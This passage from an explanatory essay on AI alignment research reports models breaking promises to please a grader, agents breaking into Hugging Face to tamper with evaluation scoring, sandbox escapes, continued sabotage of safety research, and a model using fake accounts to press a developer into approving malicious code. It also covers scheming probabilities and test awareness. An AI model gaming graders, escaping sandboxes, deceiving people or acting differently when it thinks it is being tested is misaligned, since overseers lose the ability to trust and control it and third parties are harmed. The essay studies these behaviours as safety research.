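To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method. The possible reasons they give include that the original model already favored the grader and that this version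 had learned its preference less robustly than the other two.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on improving its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so the later models had not just become more responsive to any newly learned preference. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

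Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each snapshot broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
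|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The late model already broke the promise most of the time before it read any of the documents, at a rate close to its later 87 percent, so the documents did not make it less honest. It mostly stopped when documents led it to believe that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said that its developers' leaders wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

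The measure does not show why a model wants the grader's approval. A system that values reward for its own sake and a schemer would both side with the grader while the grader is watching. The experiment is therefore evidence that this training run strengthened a disposition they share, but it does not measure how many schemers training produces.

Models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding cheating increased bad behavior on unrelated prompts. A prompt that reduced the conflict between the rewarded and intended behavior partly prevented this, much as the security-class explanation did for insecure code.

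The increase during ordinary training may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results can be right. If they are, whether the disposition grows must depend on something other than reinforcement learning itself.

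If it does grow, the remedy that worked for the coin game may fail. Placing the coin randomly in a few levels helped because an agent that ignored it lost reward in those levels. A model that correctly works out what the grader wants loses no reward in any training environment, however varied the environments are. The model also doesn't have to mention the grader in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness when neither the prompt nor the model's stated reasoning mentioned grading.

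### Why varied training could favor general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures on a trait quantitatively so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

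A simple textbook case, not specific to that framework, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model uses a strategy with probability p, and that a single adjustable score, the log-odds of p, controls how often. If the strategy earns an average reward of r₁ and the alternative earns r₀, gradient ascent on the average reward changes the score at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

A strategy spreads if it earns more reward, but a rare one spreads slowly because the model seldom tries it. When the model's probability p of trying a strategy is small, p grows at a rate proportional to p², so the time the strategy needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/p.

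Suppose a model can learn either a separate habit for each environment or one general strategy that works in all of them. At first, it uses the right habit in each environment 1 time in 100 and the general strategy 1 time in 100,000. In a single environment, the habit becomes common about a thousand times sooner. If training is spread evenly over many environments, each habit gets practice only in its own, while the general strategy gets practice in all of them. With a thousand environments, the two become common at about the same time, and with more, the general strategy becomes common first. If its initial probability were ten times lower, it would need ten times as many environments to become common as soon as the habits.

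*Physics of RL* reports the same kind of trade-off in a separate toy model. Enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however improbable it is at the start. The boundary where it becomes dominant is approximately a straight line when initial probability and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The Bayesian learner of the earlier sections would switch to the general strategy much sooner. The chance of having the right habit in all E environments is 1 in 100^E. With three environments that is one in a million, less than the general strategy's 1 in 100,000. So even when the prior favors a general strategy over a patchwork of habits, gradient-based learning may still find the patchwork first, because the habits are easier to discover one at a time. A count of possible models, even one weighted by volume, leaves out how easily training can find them. *The behavioral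 selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats both the prior and selection during training as necessary for a prediction.

The calculation holds only if practicing a strategy in one environment strengthens it in the others. If "find out what the grader rewards" is a separate skill in programming, medicine and chess, training in varied environments gives it no advantage. The calculation also doesn't favor bad strategies in particular. "Do what the developers intended" works in many environments too, and it earns as much as reward-seeking where the grader rewards exactly what they intended. Reward-seeking gains an advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes.

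Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study selection in a more literal sense, where whole agents are copied or discarded. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent, and only agents that took the rewarded action are copied. Agents that always choose the task die out the first time following the rule is rewarded. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of copies choose the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy then takes the rewarded action only 68 percent of the time on average. But if the environment rewards only finishing tasks, selection favors agents that ignore the rule. Brennan and colleagues tested parts of this account on small neural networks, and don't claim that it describes how language models learn.

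### Training good dispositions

Good habits, like bad ones, sometimes spread to unrelated situations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. When the models were then tested on fictional dilemmas they faced themselves, their rate of misbehavior fell to about zero, even though the training examples were about other people's choices. Training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

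Training directly on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but did not improve the results of separate audits. The model learned the narrow solution here, which was the harder one to get in the medical experiment. One possible reason is that a chat model already behaves well in most situations, so training can fix a few more cases without changing its general character, whereas giving one kind of deliberately harmful answer conflicts with that character. Explaining the reasons for good conduct may work better because those reasons apply to more than one situation. The comparison of efficiency and stability could test this idea, but nobody has yet run it on these models.

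OpenAI obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main findings on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The improvement extended to subjects outside the training data and to separate alignment tests, and the model was also more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for these models, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

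Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less hopeful about alignment training overall. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The successes show that good dispositions can spread, but a developer can't assume that a particular one has.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

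In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an investigation published the following month, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. According to Brennan and colleagues' summary of the findings, much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

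The agents' behavior does not look arbitrary, even though the situation was unfamiliar. Hundreds of them put the equivalent of hours of skilled work into the same unusual aim, which Højmark and colleagues would expect from models that have learned to care about their grader. If training had left the agents' responses to chance, some might have stopped working and others might have done unrelated things.

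However, this evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Agents that run on the same model share its weights, so 700 of them provide less evidence than 700 separate training runs would. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so an idea that occurred to a few could have spread to the rest. To distinguish a common disposition from imitation, researchers would have to put similar agents in the same situation without letting them communicate, and count how many still targeted the grader.

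About 500 agents did not join the attack. The investigation also documented refusals, restraint and agents helping others with no benefit to themselves. Any disposition the agents shared therefore did not determine what each of them did. Brennan and colleagues note that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behavior. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source, but showing this would require earlier snapshots of the same models, as in the o3 experiment.

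## How large a share of possible behavior is dangerous

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were both skilled and harmful. How common that combination is among possible AI systems depends on which systems we count and how much weight we give each one.

### Noise, simple rules and human characters

If every function that fits the training data has equal weight, almost none of them are dangerous in this sense. Suppose a robot has ten possible moves at each step, and a harmful plan requires 20 particular moves in a row. A function chosen at random picks its move in each new situation independently, so its chance of carrying out the plan is one in 10^20. Even if a million different plans led to the same harm, the chance would be at most one in 10^14. The robot could still injure someone by accident, but it would almost certainly not keep trying to.

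Random weights favor simple rules over such noise, and a network can follow a simple rule skillfully, as the coin agents did when they ran to the end of each level. The rule may be the one the designers intended, a substitute that coincides with it in training, or the pursuit of reward itself. Which of these takes the fewest bits to specify depends on the training tasks. Suppose a network could learn either a separate habit for each kind of task, at 50 bits each, or a single rule, "find out what the grader rewards and do it", at 1,000 bits. The single rule is shorter if there are more than 20 kinds of task. "Do what the developers want" might also take 1,000 bits, but a network that follows this rule loses reward wherever the grader makes a mistake, unless it stores the mistake as an exception, which takes additional bits.

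These bit counts are invented, and a rule about graders would take far more bits to specify in an untrained network, which has no concept of a grader. A pretrained language model already has the concept. It has also learned to imitate many human characters, so small changes to its weights mostly lead to behavior that resembles something in human text. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". A commenter on that piece went further, arguing that today's AI looks more like "multitudes of humans" than like a ruthless optimizer. In the commenter's view, good behavior is such a large target in the prior that training agents on long tasks won't move them outside it.

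Nobody has measured the size of that target. Human text also contains many liars and villains, and the insecure-code experiments suggest that narrow training can make a model act like them. If a pretrained model imitates a treacherous employee in one conversation in 1,000, training only has to raise that character's odds by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits, to make it as common as all the other characters combined.

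In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger already thought scheming unlikely in a model that only learns to predict text. He now worries mainly about later reinforcement learning on long tasks, which selects for agents that pursue goals over long periods. He thinks most such agents would have a reason to fake good behavior. One reply is that human text contains no real examples of a superintelligence that successfully hides its aims, so a bad character learned from that text would probably misbehave in ways people could notice.

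### Assuming a capable planner

Counting only systems that plan well excludes the harmless noise. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes agreed that counting is evidence against a network being able to deceive people over a long period. Networks with random weights can't do it, GPT-2 couldn't, and he saw some limits even in GPT-5. But the premise of arguments about powerful AI is that training has already produced this ability, so its rarity among all networks no longer matters. If one function in 10^20 plans well, and half of those would take power, then a randomly chosen good planner has a 50% chance of being dangerous, even though a randomly chosen function is almost certainly harmless.

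This reasoning is valid, but the fraction could still be a half or a millionth. The reasoning also assumes that a competent model pursues goals coherently and strategically, whereas a model might finish a long software project with a loose collection of habits and short-term aims. Carlsmith warns that scheming may require more coherent and strategic pursuit of goals than even highly capable AI systems need. Byrnes himself said that the coin agents were far from capable of scheming, and he was not sure scheming was a good way to think about current language models either.

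One way to estimate the dangerous share starts from the claim that many different goals call for the same harmful means. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or disable its off switch, after which it can bring about any of nine others. If the agent's ranking of the ten outcomes is random, there is a nine in ten chance that its favorite requires disabling the switch. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would both disable it, because neither could make anything after being shut down.

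The nine-in-ten figure assumes every ranking is equally likely, so it has the same weakness as other counts of goals. Real agents may also care how an outcome comes about, for instance if they want to obey people. And if disabling the switch usually fails and leads to retraining, an agent with modest aims may do better by cooperating. However, the argument applies to more than schemers. Carlsmith points out that a system that cares only about reward in the current episode could also fake good behavior, or even try to escape, if that brought it more reward.

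### Depth, sudden switches and the cost of scheming

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that the biases of real networks make scheming less likely. A schemer needs several steps of reasoning to conclude that it should perform well for now, and long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement in a shallow network. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, because residual connections let signals bypass many of the layers.

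This limits how much a network can work out in one pass, and the limit loosens as developers build networks with more layers. A language model also makes another pass for every word it writes. If it has 100 layers and writes 1,000 words of reasoning, it can apply up to 100,000 layers in sequence, which should be plenty for a short argument about power. People could read that reasoning, so the limit on layers is a better reason to expect visible scheming than no scheming. That visibility may not last. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before their release and found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

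Belrose and Pope's other main reason is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer must change its behavior sharply when subtle cues suggest that it is no longer in a test and could escape. But language models learn to respond sharply to small changes that matter, such as the word "not" in an instruction. A model that already has an internal signal for "this is a test" might need only a small adjustment to act on it. In the insecure-code experiments, some models learned to be hostile only when a trigger phrase appeared, so a network can learn such a switch. But those models were trained on examples of both kinds of behavior. A schemer never encounters its real opportunity in training, so its change of behavior would have to come from planning.

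They also compare networks to isolated parts of the brain. The language areas of the cortex model language, and nobody suspects them of doing so in pursuit of a hidden aim. But whole people do scheme, so the comparison fits a model that only predicts text better than it fits an agent trained to pursue goals over several days.

Carlsmith puts more hope in the disadvantage created by a schemer's extra reasoning, and suggests ways to increase it. Developers could put models under time pressure, or make it harder for them to distinguish traps from real chances to escape. They could also train against long-term goals before a model understands its situation. Some of these measures might make the models less useful. The disadvantage also depends on what the schemer does. A schemer that deliberately fails at tasks developers can check loses reward by definition, but one that works hard and waits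 may lose very little.

### Estimates from 0.1 to 25 percent

Published probabilities of scheming differ by a factor of at least 250. Wheaton gives a low estimate in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, where "deceptive alignment" means roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment requires four properties, including goal-directed behavior, and that pretraining is unlikely to produce long-term goals.

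| Source | Probability of scheming | Which systems it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | Perhaps 0.1% or less | Future AI systems in which scheming would have to emerge spontaneously |
| Wheaton | Less than 1% | Transformative AI that developers pretrain and then teach, through human feedback on diverse tasks, to follow directions within ethical limits |
| Carlsmith | About 25% | Coherently goal-directed, situationally aware systems somewhat better than humans, trained with 2023 methods on long, varied tasks |
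| Hubinger | No number, but the default outcome | Models tested so thoroughly that they must fully understand what their developers want |

Belrose and Pope's estimate covers a wider range of systems than Carlsmith's, but that difference can't easily explain the gap between them. Suppose that a fraction q of future systems meets Carlsmith's conditions and that no other system schemes. Carlsmith's estimate of 25 percent then implies an overall probability of 0.25q, which matches Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent only if q is 0.4 percent, or one system in 250. Anyone who expects a larger share of advanced systems to be goal-directed and aware of their situation can't accept both estimates.

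Carlsmith would also lower his own figure for schemers that actively sabotage their training and raise it for more powerful models, which have better prospects of taking over and of cooperating with other AI systems. He expects that fairly simple changes, such as training on shorter tasks, could reduce the probability.

All these numbers express degrees of belief, not frequencies. A 25 percent probability could mean that a quarter of training runs produce a schemer, or that there is a one in four chance that nearly every run does and otherwise almost none do. If developers train ten such models, the chance of at least one schemer is about 94 percent in the first case, assuming the runs are independent, and about 25 percent in the second.

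### Models, inputs and occasions

A trained model's danger also depends on how many inputs lead it to cause harm and how often people use it. Suppose people use a model a billion times. If every model that training could produce fails on one input in 100,000, there will be about 10,000 failures. If only one model in a hundred is bad but that model fails on one input in 1,000, the average is again 10,000, but there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about a million.

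The average also doesn't show which occasions go wrong. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, at random, has the same failure rate as a schemer that tries to disable its monitors on the one request in a million that gives it the chance. But the schemer acts when it is most likely to succeed, and a single attempt might be enough.

Ordinary testing can rule out only fairly high rates. If a model fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is about

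p = 3/n.

A model that passes 100,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion uses. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

Even these limits assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If the 100,000 tests consist of 1,000 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends only on the scenario, there are only about 1,000 independent observations, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If the model behaves well because it recognizes tests, the calculation gives no limit on its failure rate in real use.

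### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have developed methods to estimate rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one to four layers. For inputs drawn at random from a chosen source, they estimated how often a model's top prediction for the next word would be a particular word it rarely predicts.

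One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different source that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only if three particular words appear in three particular places, and each appears there independently one time in 1,000. The failure rate is one in a billion. If testers instead make each word appear half the time, the model fails on one test in eight. Each word is now 500 times as common as before, so testers count each failure as 1/500³ of a failure. Multiplying one eighth by 1/500³ gives the original rate of one in a billion, which testers can now estimate from a few hundred samples.

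The other family fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often this activity would reach the range that produces the rare output. Both families did better than ordinary sampling in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that nearly trigger the failure. For a schemer, the search would have to invent a convincing opportunity to take power. Extrapolating from internal activity doesn't need such an input, but it assumes that the fitted distribution is still accurate far from the observed activity.

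In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that a given request produces the harmful behavior. This probability can sometimes be measured even if the behavior never appears when the model answers each request once. For example, the probability of a specific harmful text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive words. The researchers then look at how the highest probability grows as they include more requests, and extend the trend to larger numbers of requests.

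Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests produces the behavior with probability 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 10^−4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the most dangerous of 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a probability of 10^−1. A beta test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly not produce the behavior, but wider use soon would.

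Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and that the most dangerous of them continue the trend seen in testing. A model that gradually becomes more likely to help as requests become more persuasive may satisfy the second assumption, but a schemer that cooperates until it is confident of success might show no trend before it acts.

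### Sandbox escapes and test awareness

Measured rates can change greatly from one model to the next. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model was less likely to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI system can reach. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

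If a count of possible models fixed the share of bad dispositions, that share would not fall more than twelvefold between two versions of a product. But the two versions are different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one training method. The rates also come from scenarios that invite a particular kind of misbehavior, so they are weak evidence of how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use.

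The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) saw similar differences in tests of sabotage. None of the models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted. When a sabotage attempt was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. By the p = 3/n rule, zero failures in 300 trials would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 1 percent.

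Models' awareness of tests makes all such rates harder to interpret. In 96 percent of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic examined its own behavioral audits with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test appeared to affect a substantial choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

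How much this could matter follows from a simple average. If a model treats a share a of scenarios as tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, the measured misbehavior rate of 3.1 percent would imply a rate of about 5.4 percent in the rest. If it suspected a test in 96 percent, the implied rate would be about 78 percent. Both are extreme cases, since the 43 and 96 percent figures come from other tests and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, the rate in the remaining scenarios is also 3.1 percent.

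Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

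Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, though good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less trust.

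According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of tests explains this. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same model through the same scenarios while strengthening or suppressing its internal signal that it is being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2 give little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behavior.
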